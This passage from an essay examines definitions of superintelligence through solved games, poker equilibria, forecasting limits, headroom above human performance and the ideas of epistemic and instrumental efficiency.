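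The distinction between capability and power is sound. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will probably lose to a decent club player, but is still much better at chess. The distinction doesn't refute any definition of superintelligence, because all of them describe what a system can do, not what it controls. It does refute the inference from "better at everything" to "in charge of everything". Even that argument needs some care, because persuading people, making money and planning a campaign are themselves cognitive domains. A system far better than everyone at these would find some outside obstacles easier to overcome than we do, though probably not all of them.

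### Better at two thousand things

In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ability has many parts. They imagine a man who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. It's hard to say which is smarter. But if she is better at two thousand things and he is better at one, it seems silly to insist that they are equally smart. We don't need to give humans, chatbots and fruit flies exact scores to see this.

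Suppose the sister's lead in each of her skills is as large as the brother's lead in music. He then comes out ahead only if music counts for more than the other two thousand skills put together. If his lead in music is ten times as large as each of hers, music still has to count for more than 1/11 of the total, which is about 180 times its equal share. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is a Model Y for every Model X, but nearly all plausible models rank the sister above the brother. They rely on the same reasoning when they say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

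This reply answers only one of the five arguments, their claim that abilities don't lie on one line. It doesn't solve the problem of who writes the list, because anyone can turn one skill into two thousand by counting sonnets, limericks and birthday verses separately. It assumes we can already tell who is better at each thing, which is what Lawrence wanted a definition for. It also assumes someone can be good at two thousand things at once, which Goldfeder and colleagues doubt for machines. Finally, it doesn't settle whether the sister has any power.

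The reply is unnecessary under Yudkowsky's 2016 definition, because the machine is ahead or level in every domain and so can't come out behind under any set of weights. Bostrom's definition and the one in the 2025 book both allow exceptions, so they depend on the two thousand things.

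## What it means to perform optimally

Under Yudkowsky's definition, a superintelligence can tie with people in a domain if its performance there is optimal. This rule can be applied only where a best possible performance exists and somebody can recognise it. Tic-tac-toe meets both requirements, as do several much harder games that researchers have solved by computer.

### Solved games

Researchers distinguish three degrees of solving a game. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if someone has proved what happens when both sides play perfectly, even if nobody knows how to play that way. It is *weakly solved* if there is also a known strategy that achieves this result from the opening position. It is *strongly solved* if the best result is known for every position that can arise, including those reached only through blunders.

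Hex is the usual example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself, as if she were second. If the strategy required a cell she already had, she could place a stone anywhere else. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible, so the first player must be the one who has it. The argument doesn't show what the strategy is, and nobody knows one for large boards.

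Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) weakly solved checkers in *Checkers Is Solved*, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to examine one by one. They worked backward from the end of the game, calculating the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, and stored these 39 trillion positions in a database. Another program searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached the database. To prove that Black can avoid losing, the search must consider every move White might make, but it needs only one good reply to each. It therefore had to examine only about 10^14 positions, or one in five million.

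Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, also concluded that perfect play leads to a draw in Othello, which has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa used an existing program, Edax, to predict the results of 2,587 positions with 50 of the 64 squares still empty, chosen so that if every prediction was right, the game had to be a draw. Proving the predictions meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions. At the search speed Takizawa reports, this would take a single three-gigahertz processor core more than 1,300 years, so Takizawa used a supercomputer.

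Chess has a strong solution only for endings. Programs start with every checkmate, find the positions one move earlier, and keep working backwards. The free chess site Lichess reports in *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* that tables for all positions with up to seven pieces took five months to finish. In one of those positions the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (single moves by either player). Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables, which covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path. These make up 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions and take 63 tebibytes. At the same rate of compression the full set would need nearly 4,800 tebibytes, and Lichess says it is "not on the horizon".

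Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* reports that chess as a whole was still unsolved during the 2026 world championship match, and that most games between the strongest programs end in draws. This suggests that perfect chess is a draw but doesn't prove it, since both programs could be missing the same win.

Researchers continue to solve smaller games. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a complete look-up table for the standard game, calculated in 47 hours on one processor core. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) does the same for a reduced version of a one-player puzzle. In *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025), a program finds the best move in any position of a small new game in about 0.4 milliseconds, so it doesn't need a table.

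Optimal play in Go depends on details of the rules. Every version of Go needs a rule to stop players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever. Older solutions used a simple rule that mainly prevents immediate repetition, while the Chinese rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved boards of up to 30 points under the strict rule (a standard board has 361). On a four-by-seven board, the first player can win all 28 points under the simple rule but only 12 under the strict one. They also found the exact move at which the previously published line of perfect play stops working, so a machine that had memorised that line would play optimally under the simple rule but make a mistake under the strict one.

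Poker is harder to solve because the players can't see each other's cards. Bowling, Burch and colleagues tackled a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 article. A perfect player has to be unpredictable, because betting only on good hands reveals them. The goal is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

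Their program, Cepheus, approached the equilibrium by playing against itself. At each decision it kept a running total for each possible action, called its *regret*, of how much better it would have done by always choosing that action there. It then chose actions in proportion to their regret and reset any negative total to zero, so that an action that had looked bad could quickly return once it became useful. After 1,579 rounds of this, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of computers, the strategy was very close to perfect. Even an opponent who knew it completely and never made a mistake could win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. (The big blind is the compulsory bet that sets the stakes.)

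Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a lifetime of play probably wouldn't reveal that Cepheus is imperfect. Someone who played the ideal counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about five big blinds, so it moves the average over a lifetime by about 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. To be 95 per cent confident that Cepheus was beatable, the player would need an average win of 1.64 times that, or just over one thousandth of a big blind per hand. Cepheus loses less than that on average.

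Read literally, the optimality clause excludes Cepheus because of that last thousandth, as it excludes the postcode reader. Both would qualify if the clause allowed a small tolerance. The poker standard offers a principled way to set the tolerance, which is to ignore any shortfall too small to detect in a human lifetime of play.

### Unbeatable play and winning play

A strategy can be impossible to beat on average and still win very little. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who chooses at random, with equal probability for each shape, averages 0 against any opponent. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, this is the only strategy guaranteed not to be exploitable, and people are bad at it because they are bad at being random.

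Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25 per round.

| Strategy | Average against this opponent | Average against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 |
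| Toss a coin: heads paper, tails random | 0.125 | −0.5 |

Always playing paper is the *best response* to this opponent, meaning that no other strategy earns more against them, but it loses to someone who notices and switches to scissors. The last row is a compromise, with half the profit and half the risk. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes another, which starts with the safe strategy and switches to a best response only if the opponent shows a clear weakness. But an opponent could play rock for fifty rounds just to provoke the switch.

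Prediction gives a large advantage against real people. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, paid 52 students to play 300 rounds each against a program. The basic version used five simple models, which predicted a student's next move from the last one, two, three, four or five moves. Before each round, it chose the model that had done best over the previous five rounds. The program beat more than 95 per cent of the students, whereas a random player would have finished ahead of only about half. Its best result against a student was 198 wins, 55 draws and 47 losses. Eleven students faced a version with ten models, which finished about 36 rounds ahead on average.

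The students played rock slightly too often, about 107 times in 300, against 96 for paper and 97 for scissors. Always playing paper would have gained only about ten rounds, so most of the program's lead must have come from patterns in the order of their moves. But the program wasn't a best response. Against those eleven students, the model that used the last four moves would have finished about 48 rounds ahead if it had played every round and the students had made the same moves.

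Recent language models are also better than people at this, though still imperfect. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with 411 people in 300-round games against 15 programs with predictable habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than the people did, mainly because they spotted the patterns sooner. But both the models and the people did little better than chance against the most complicated non-adaptive program, which a player who knew its habits could have beaten easily.

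The same poker programs can even rank differently under the two standards. The losses below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the programs are successive University of Alberta entries in an annual competition.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |

The 2009 program did slightly better than its predecessor in matches against Cepheus, but its worst-case performance was much worse. Cepheus won only about 4 per cent of what a perfect exploiter would have won from the 2009 program, because Cepheus doesn't try to exploit its opponents. Safe play in poker still makes money against fallible people, unlike random play in rock-paper-scissors, because many of their mistakes lose money against any opponent. Among visitors to the Cepheus website who had played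 at least 500 hands, even the most successful fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, whereas professionals commonly aim to win 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker opponent.

Tic-tac-toe is somewhere between the two. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so a complete solution rates them as equal. But against a beginner who replies at random, a machine that opens in the corner gets a winning position 87.5 per cent of the time, and one that opens in the centre only 50 per cent. Neither machine ever loses, but they would have very different records against such beginners.

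The standard degrees of solving a game mostly don't reflect this difference. Arbital's example of optimal performance is checkers as of 2007, yet Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their proof may not show how to win after an opponent's losing mistake. Takizawa's Othello player is likewise guaranteed at least a draw, but not a win after its opponent blunders.

*Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes an intermediate standard that fixes this. It covers every position that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything, so the perfect side always takes a win that the opponent gives away. It also covers far fewer positions than a strong solution, about 9,000 times fewer for Connect Four. But when several moves lead to the same result under perfect play, the program chooses between them by a fixed, arbitrary rule, so a tic-tac-toe program built this way might always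 open in the centre.

Winning moves also differ in quality. Lichess describes tables that rank moves in a won chess ending by how fast they give checkmate, how soon they reach a simpler won position, or how surely they avoid the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. These tables can recommend different moves. All of these moves are optimal if only the result counts, but otherwise the optimal move depends on which measure is chosen.

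Yudkowsky describes the top level as performing as well as possible, which leaves open which standard applies. In tic-tac-toe, the standard could be never losing or beating as many opponents as possible. These are most sensibly read as separate domains, just as the logical game is a separate domain from the wider contest to be declared the winner. A careful child is already optimal at never losing, but not at beating as many schoolchildren as possible. In that second domain, a superintelligence would have to do much better than her or prove that it couldn't. The optimal strategy there also differs from school to school, because the best trap depends on who is likely to fall into it.

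### Information and time

The best possible performance also depends on what a player is allowed to know. Playing rock-paper-scissors randomly is unbeatable only if neither player sees the other's choice in time. A robot with a camera and a mechanical hand fast enough to respond to a hand shape as it forms would win every round against everybody, including a random player. Whether the camera counts as cheating or as a better way to play depends on how the domain is defined.

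Hidden information also complicates the idea of a best move in a particular position. Suppose a poker pot holds three chips and the opponent bets one more. Calling costs one chip and wins four if the opponent is bluffing, so it is profitable on average if more than a fifth of such bets are bluffs. Calling is therefore right against someone who bluffs 30 per cent of the time but wrong against someone who bluffs only 10 per cent of the time, even if the cards and bets are identical. Bowling and colleagues say that "strongly solved" isn't well defined for poker because the value of a position in the middle of a hand depends on how the players behave, which the position doesn't reveal.

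Optimal play depends on the time available, even in games where nothing is hidden. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that games like chess can in principle be solved, and a short program could find perfect play if it had unlimited time. Under a time limit, the optimal program is the one that plays best in the time allowed, and a different limit can favor a different program. For example, Edax is among the strongest Othello programs at ten seconds a move, but Takizawa had to modify it because its method was poorly suited to solving positions over tens of minutes.

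The usual definitions of weak and strong solutions therefore require the strategy to work with "reasonable" resources, a term open to interpretation. Takizawa concedes that the Othello result only just meets this standard, because some positions still take a lot of computing. The checkers program needs roughly two minutes of searching when a game leaves the stored part of its proof. In a match with ten seconds a move, either program could lose on time to a weaker player, even though it can play perfectly given enough time.

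The limits on performance have to be part of the task, such as one minute a move on any hardware, and they have to be the same for everyone. Judging each machine by what is possible with its own resources would make the standard far too easy. A pocket calculator running the best chess program that can fit on its chip would count as optimal, even though it would lose to any decent player. By the same standard, a calculator that made perfect use of its chip in every domain would be a superintelligence.

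This makes the standard meaningful but hard to check. Nobody knows how well the best possible physical machine could play chess at a minute a move, just as nobody knows how to play chess perfectly. AIXI doesn't help, because its guarantee of the highest average score assumes unlimited computing. The standard is easy to check in small games like tic-tac-toe, where a perfect strategy fits on a sheet of paper and takes no noticeable time to follow.

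### Problems with no best answer

Some problems have no best answer. If two people each name a whole number and the larger one wins, every choice loses to some larger number, so no player can be optimal, however intelligent.

The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that something similar can happen with the speed of computer programs. His *speedup theorem* says that there are problems for which every correct program has a much faster rival. Write T_A(n) for the number of steps that program A takes on input n. We can choose in advance how large the improvement should be, for example an exponential one. Blum proved that there is then a problem with yes-or-no answers such that, for every program A that solves it, another program B also solves it and

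2^(T_B(n)) ≤ T_A(n)

for all but a finite number of inputs n.

If A takes 2^1000 steps on some large input, B takes at most 1,000. The theorem applies to B as well, so there is also a program C that is exponentially faster than B, and so on without end. Each new program may gain its advantage only on larger inputs than the last, so the running time on any one input doesn't fall forever. The proof gives no general method for finding the faster program. Blum constructed his problems to prove the theorem, and they don't come up in ordinary work. But a definition that covers *all* cognitive domains covers these too, and Good's definition failed because of a single domain.

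When no best possible score exists, a machine can usually still meet the first half of Yudkowsky's definition by being strongly superhuman. If scores have no upper limit, there is always room to be far better than the best human. But this can fail when scores get ever closer to a limit without reaching it. Suppose a player who names the whole number n scores 1 − 1/n, and the best human names 1,000 and scores 0.999. If "far better" means a lead of at least 0.05, a strongly superhuman machine would need to score at least 1.049, which is impossible. No machine can be optimal either, because naming a larger number always gives a higher score.

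The fix for the postcode reader also works here if the tolerance is measured from the limit. With a tolerance of 0.01, the machine must score at least 0.99, but it must also match the human's 0.999, so the pass mark is 0.999. The machine can reach it by naming 1,000 or any larger number. The pass mark is always achievable, because it is either a score that a human has already achieved or one below the limit.

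However, "the best human" is no better defined than the best machine. A person who sees that the machine named a million can name a million and one. In Blum's problems, too, whoever writes the second program can in principle beat the first, so the ranking depends on who goes last. Fixing the conditions beforehand solves this. If a contest allows only programs of up to a million characters, runs them on one kind of computer and tests them on a fixed set of inputs, there are finitely many possible entries, so at least one must be the fastest, even if nobody can tell which.

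A safer optimality clause would count a machine as optimal if it performs as well as anything could under preset limits on information, time and equipment, or so nearly as well that a lifetime of testing wouldn't reveal the difference.

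## How much room there is above human performance

The optimality clause allows a superintelligence merely to match people in domains where human performance is already optimal. If most domains are like that, a superintelligence would often be no better than people, and the term would mean less than it seems to. The clause hardly matters outside children's games if such domains are rare.

There is little room above human performance on tasks that people already do almost perfectly and on tasks that nobody can do well. Better instruments or methods may make improvement possible on the hard tasks, but they can't improve on an answer that is already correct, such as a phone number.

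### Tasks people already do almost perfectly

AI Impacts (2022) gives choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and recording a phone number as everyday examples of tasks with little room above human performance. People already get most of the available value, so a machine that understood your tastes perfectly could choose only a slightly better lunch. It could still do all of these tasks much faster or more cheaply, which would matter to a call centre that records a million numbers a day. The amount of headroom therefore depends on whether the score includes time and cost.

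Perception is a less obvious example. Psychologists compare people with an *ideal observer*, a calculation of the best judgement anyone could make from the same noisy signals. In the best-known experiment, Ernst and Banks (2002) had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, touch or both, and added noise to the picture to make sight less reliable.

Suppose a person's judgements scatter around the true height with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres by sight and 4 by touch. The ideal observer takes a weighted average in which each sense counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared). Sight gets a weight of (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/16) = 0.64, and touch gets 0.36. The variance of the combined judgement is

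1 / (1/9 + 1/16) = 5.76,

which is a standard deviation of 2.4 millimetres, better than either sense alone.

Ernst and Banks found that people came very close to this. As the picture got noisier, they shifted towards touch by about as much as the formula requires. According to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, many other experiments have found the same, for example with sight and hearing, and some report optimal performance with as many as eight cues. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, had people hold a disk edge-on between thumb and forefinger. The gap between the fingers is one cue to the disk's size and the dent its edge makes in the skin is another, and people combined the two optimally.

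In other studies, people fell short of the ideal. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, thirty people judged weights by sight, touch and both. On average they were more precise with both senses than with their better single sense, but less precise than the ideal, and six did worse with two senses than with one. Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, asked people to enclose objects on a screen with cursors they moved by hand. The results followed the pattern the formula predicts, but the measured values consistently differed from the predicted ones.

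It is also easy to look nearly optimal. In the ridge example, someone who gave sight and touch equal weight would have a standard deviation of 2.5 millimetres, and it takes more than a thousand judgements to tell that from the optimal 2.4.

More importantly, the ideal observer has the same sensory noise as a person. A cheap pair of digital calipers measures a ridge to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, roughly a hundred times better than the ideal observer in the example. So people are close to optimal at combining information from their own eyes and fingers, but they measure ridges far less accurately than is possible. These experiments show a limit on machine performance only when the machine has to use human senses, and few useful tasks require that.

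Human reasoning leaves more room for improvement, even when everyone has the same information. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* contrasts people's good performance in perception with their performance in tasks such as guessing a stranger's occupation from a description. Suppose a town has twenty shop assistants for every librarian, and the description "quiet and bookish" fits 80 per cent of librarians and 10 per cent of shop assistants. The chance that a quiet, bookish person from these two groups is a librarian is 0.8 / (0.8 + 2), or about 29 per cent. Most people would guess librarian because they ignore how many more shop assistants there are, so a machine that did this calculation would guess more accurately.

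### Tasks too hard for anyone

Some systems are *chaotic*, which means that small differences in their starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Let e be the error in today's measurements, d the number of days the error takes to double, and L the error at which a forecast becomes useless. The forecast is then good for

T = d × log₂(L / e)

days. If the error doubles every two days and starts at a hundredth of L, T is about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate extend that to about 20 days, and the next extra week costs another factor of ten.

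Real weather is probably harder than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If perfect measurements of continent-sized features allowed an eight-day forecast, and measuring the next size down added four days, the next two, and so on, the total would never pass 16 days, however fine the measurements became. Lorenz's work led to an estimated limit of about two weeks. The MIT climatologist Judah Cohen says in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) that many researchers still think nobody can forecast beyond it.

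Forecasts still had plenty of room to improve within the limit. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* reported that the company's three-day hurricane forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. The company equates this with about a decade of progress. Each extra day requires a large improvement in accuracy because errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, gaining a day means cutting the error at any given range by 29 per cent.

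The model made this improvement without better instruments, so some of the error in earlier forecasts must have come from the forecasting models and not from chaos in the atmosphere. It learned from past weather and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, and it works from data about 100 times coarser than the specialised models need. Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands why this is enough. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on the next version, reports small but consistent further gains.

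Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms in 2026 better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead. The center's forecasters already use the model, so their judgement was apparently making its path predictions worse.

Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, predicted weekly average conditions three or four weeks ahead. For each place they estimated the chance that the week's temperature, rainfall or air pressure would fall in the lowest fifth of past values, the next fifth, and so on. Their method learns a model's typical errors from its old forecasts and corrects its new ones. In the first season of an international competition, it came first in every category, ahead of 34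 other teams and the models of six forecasting centres.

Forecasts score 0 if they are no better than historical averages and 1 if they are perfect. The correction method doubled the average score of a leading AI system from 0.03 to about 0.06, so even the corrected forecasts had only about 6 per cent less error than historical averages. The method can't predict whether it will snow on a particular day, and Cohen, who worked on it, calls its accuracy "modest" in CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks*.

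*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week limit. The researchers adjusted the starting data for past dates until an AI model reproduced the weather that followed, and got useful accuracy for at least 33 days. This required knowing the later weather, so it isn't a forecast, but it suggests that good enough starting data exist. The adjusted data helped another AI model less, so part of the gain came from cancelling out the first model's mistakes. It is also unclear whether AI weather models reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, the subject of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). If they don't, a long run of accuracy inside one of them is weak evidence of how predictable the real atmosphere is.

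For now, it looks like a superintelligence would be about as bad as we are at predicting the weather on a particular day a month ahead, but better at predicting a hurricane three days ahead.

### Steering instead of predicting

A limit on prediction doesn't limit what can be achieved to the same degree. Nobody can predict far ahead which way a broom balanced on a palm will fall, but a child can keep it upright by watching and correcting. If an error doubles every half second and she corrects it every tenth of a second, it grows by only about 15 per cent between corrections, so she never needs to predict more than a tenth of a second ahead.

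Chaos can even help an agent that steers, since a small push now can make a big difference later. But the agent has to know the state of the system well and keep monitoring and adjusting it, just as someone balancing a broom has to keep watching it and moving their hand. A rival with quicker reactions can also undo each push, or act at random to be unpredictable. Steering is therefore a strong answer to chaos when nobody is resisting, but a weaker one in a contest.

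People already handle the weather this way. Better forecasts help, but roofs and drains work whichever day it rains.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) applies the idea to planning. Sotala agrees that no machine could plan for every contingency, as fictional masterminds do. Expert players of most games can't work out a winning line from the first move either, but they beat novices by responding better as the game develops. A machine could have the same advantage over us.

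### Fields where experience doesn't help

Sotala looked for the limits of intelligence in research on human expertise. In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau listed some occupations whose experts perform well and others whose experts perform badly.

| Experts perform well | Experts perform badly |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Intelligence analysts |
| Chess masters | Stockbrokers |
| Accountants | Parole officers |
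| Test pilots | Clinical psychologists |

Feedback explains much of the difference. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether it rained. An intelligence analyst gets a new kind of problem each time and may never learn the answer, and so has little to learn from.

Experts may therefore perform badly because their field is unpredictable, in which case a superintelligence would do badly too, or because people have never had a proper chance to learn it, which would leave a lot of room above human performance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein blamed unpredictability for the poor record of long-range political forecasting, after Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than people who read the newspapers. Their example was that nobody could have forecast the sex of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao, yet the twentieth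 century would have been different if those eggs had been female.

Tetlock's later work suggests the opposite for shorter-range forecasts. In a forecasting tournament, the best amateurs, called "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. The tournament used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Those scores are equivalent to always giving a probability of about 65 per cent and 57 per cent to what then happened. In the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to 81 per cent, though the questions may have been easier.

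The questions were about events within a year or so, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union, and not about the next century. On questions like these, most people clearly forecast much less well than is possible. Sotala thinks machines could do better still, because people can usually keep only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how events will unfold. One professor predicted the course of Poland's economy after communism fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The unemployment forecast was too high because the government closed factories less ruthlessly than it had promised. A machine could add the government's caution to its model, along with thousands of other variables.

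Neil Lawrence objects that extra computing stops helping once uncertainty overwhelms the forecast. He is right, but the tournament suggests that most human forecasters fall well short of that limit. The limit can also move outward. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork before modern theory, and Cohen told CBS News that in his student days forecasts were useless by the third day. They are now often useful for seven to ten days.

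Sotala also cites a fifty-year study of people who had exceptional scores on ability tests when they were young, as evidence of how much extra ability is worth. About 1 per cent of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter of those in the top 1 per cent of ability, 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter, and 19 per cent of people selected at one in 10,000. The benefits of ability evidently don't run out within the human range, although talented people also get better schools and jobs. The study can't show what happens above that range, but Sotala argues that the width of the birth canal and the energy a brain uses have limited human intelligence, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of more intelligence ran out at the same point.

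### Go, chess and mathematics

Go shows how badly people can misjudge their distance from the best possible performance. After seeing AlphaGo, some masters concluded that they were further from perfect play than they had thought. They had been unable to notice mistakes that no opponent was strong enough to exploit. Their new estimate could be too low for the same reason, since they still can't see perfect play.

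A handicap can measure the gap between two players when the stronger one would otherwise always win. The chess grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 in 2020 when it started each game without a knight. Since then, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained for such games has beaten grandmasters at blitz with the same handicap.

The blitz results are striking because a missing knight normally decides a game between strong players, but they are better evidence of human error than of how well chess can be played. A program missing a knight would probably lose to perfect play, so it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, and it has to choose moves that make mistakes likely. People make more mistakes when they are short of time. The room above human performance in chess is therefore large, and it is larger still at a few seconds a move.

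Mathematics may have the most headroom, because there is no hardest theorem. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Agents also do more in an hour than people do, so some of their lead may come from speed and numbers rather than insight. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a head start that the 88 hours don't include.

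Genewein and colleagues also list a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. In 2017, Sotala identified mathematics as a subject that a machine could master mostly without experiments, and suggested that a machine combining learned intuition with proof-checking software might eventually surpass people.

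Chess and mathematics are poor guides to other domains because people can easily check who won a game or whether a proof is correct, even if they could never have played the game or found the proof. Nobody has an equally good way to check advice about a marriage. A machine could give far better advice than we do and we might not be able to tell, or there might be very little room for improvement.

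### Limits on any machine

Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to every superintelligence, however much computing power it has.

| Limit | Example | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light, and the least energy needed to erase a bit | How fast and cheaply anything can compute |
| Real time | Organisms and economies that nobody can simulate precisely | Learning from experiments that take years |
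| Physical manipulation | Construction needs time, energy and materials | Turning a design into an object |
| Ignorance | Every measurement has finite precision | Predicting and controlling chaotic systems |
| Complexity | Some problems take enormous numbers of steps in the worst case | Exact answers to large problems |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Questions that no method can settle |

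Many of these limits are far above human performance. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at this limit it could erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A common estimate is that a brain performs around 10^15 operations a second, which is millions of times fewer. Present-day computers are also far below the physical limit.

The complexity limits are less strict than they look because they mostly describe the worst case. Finding the shortest route through thousands of cities can take an impractical amount of work, but a route that is 1 per cent too long is good enough for a delivery company, and programs find those easily. Some of the limits are also unproven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that solving a standard kind of logic puzzle always takes exponentially more steps as the puzzle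 grows. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of it from 2026 by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude.

They concede that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. A limit prevents a machine from getting far ahead of people only where people are already close to that limit. Suppose a drug trial has to follow its patients for five years, and people usually test drugs one after another and find one that works on the tenth try. A superintelligence couldn't shorten the trial, but if it picked the right drug first, it would save 45 years.

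## Whether errors that humans can see would remain

A machine can be far better than people at a task and still get things wrong, as even the best hurricane forecasts do. Yudkowsky thinks a system meeting his definition would almost always be *efficient* relative to every person and group. It might still make errors, but nobody could predict their direction or think of a plan that served its goals better.

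### Epistemic efficiency

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* treats beliefs and plans separately. A system is *epistemically efficient* relative to you in a domain if you can't predict the direction of its errors there.

The standard example is the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, which is roughly 9 × 10^56. A superintelligence might get this wrong by 10 per cent. But you shouldn't be able to reason in advance that its estimate will be 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are so light. If that reasoning were sound, the superintelligence could follow it too, and would already have raised its estimate.

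In symbols, let A be the system's estimate of a quantity X, and let I stand for everything you know. The system is efficient relative to you if

E[X | A, I] = A,

which means that once you have heard its estimate, your own best estimate is the same number. The error X − A can be very large. It only has to average zero as far as you can tell.

People already treat the prices of heavily traded shares this way. Microsoft's shares may well rise by 20 per cent over the next six months, but someone who claims to know this from public information is almost certainly mistaken. If the evidence were that good, other traders would already have bought the shares and pushed the price up.

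An apparent exception often hides a risk. Selling options can bring in small, steady payments until a sudden price move wipes them out. A trader who makes $1 in 99 months out of 100 and loses $120 in the other has about a 70 per cent chance of three unbroken years of profit. After such a run she will look as if she has found a mistake in the market, but on average she loses 21 cents a month.

The comparison with markets is imperfect because share prices are hard to beat when traders can make money by correcting errors, and a single machine has no traders to correct it. Yudkowsky's market example also excludes private information, and the same exception has to apply to machines. If you had herring for breakfast, you can predict that a machine that has never met you will underestimate the chance that you did. Efficiency means that you can't reason better than the machine from the same facts,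 but you may have facts it lacks.

### Instrumental efficiency

A system is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. Let U measure how well its goals turn out, and suppose someone predicts that it will follow a plan π₀. You think of another plan, π₁, and as far as you can see,

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁].

You should then expect the system not to follow π₀. You can't conclude that it will follow π₁, because there may be something better that neither of you has thought of.

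Arbital's example is an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will build a factory and make a million paperclips, but you notice that it could buy a bankrupt competitor's factory for the same money and make three million. You can reject that prediction. If the AI builds anyway, either the competitor's factory had a flaw you missed, or building yields more paperclips than you thought.

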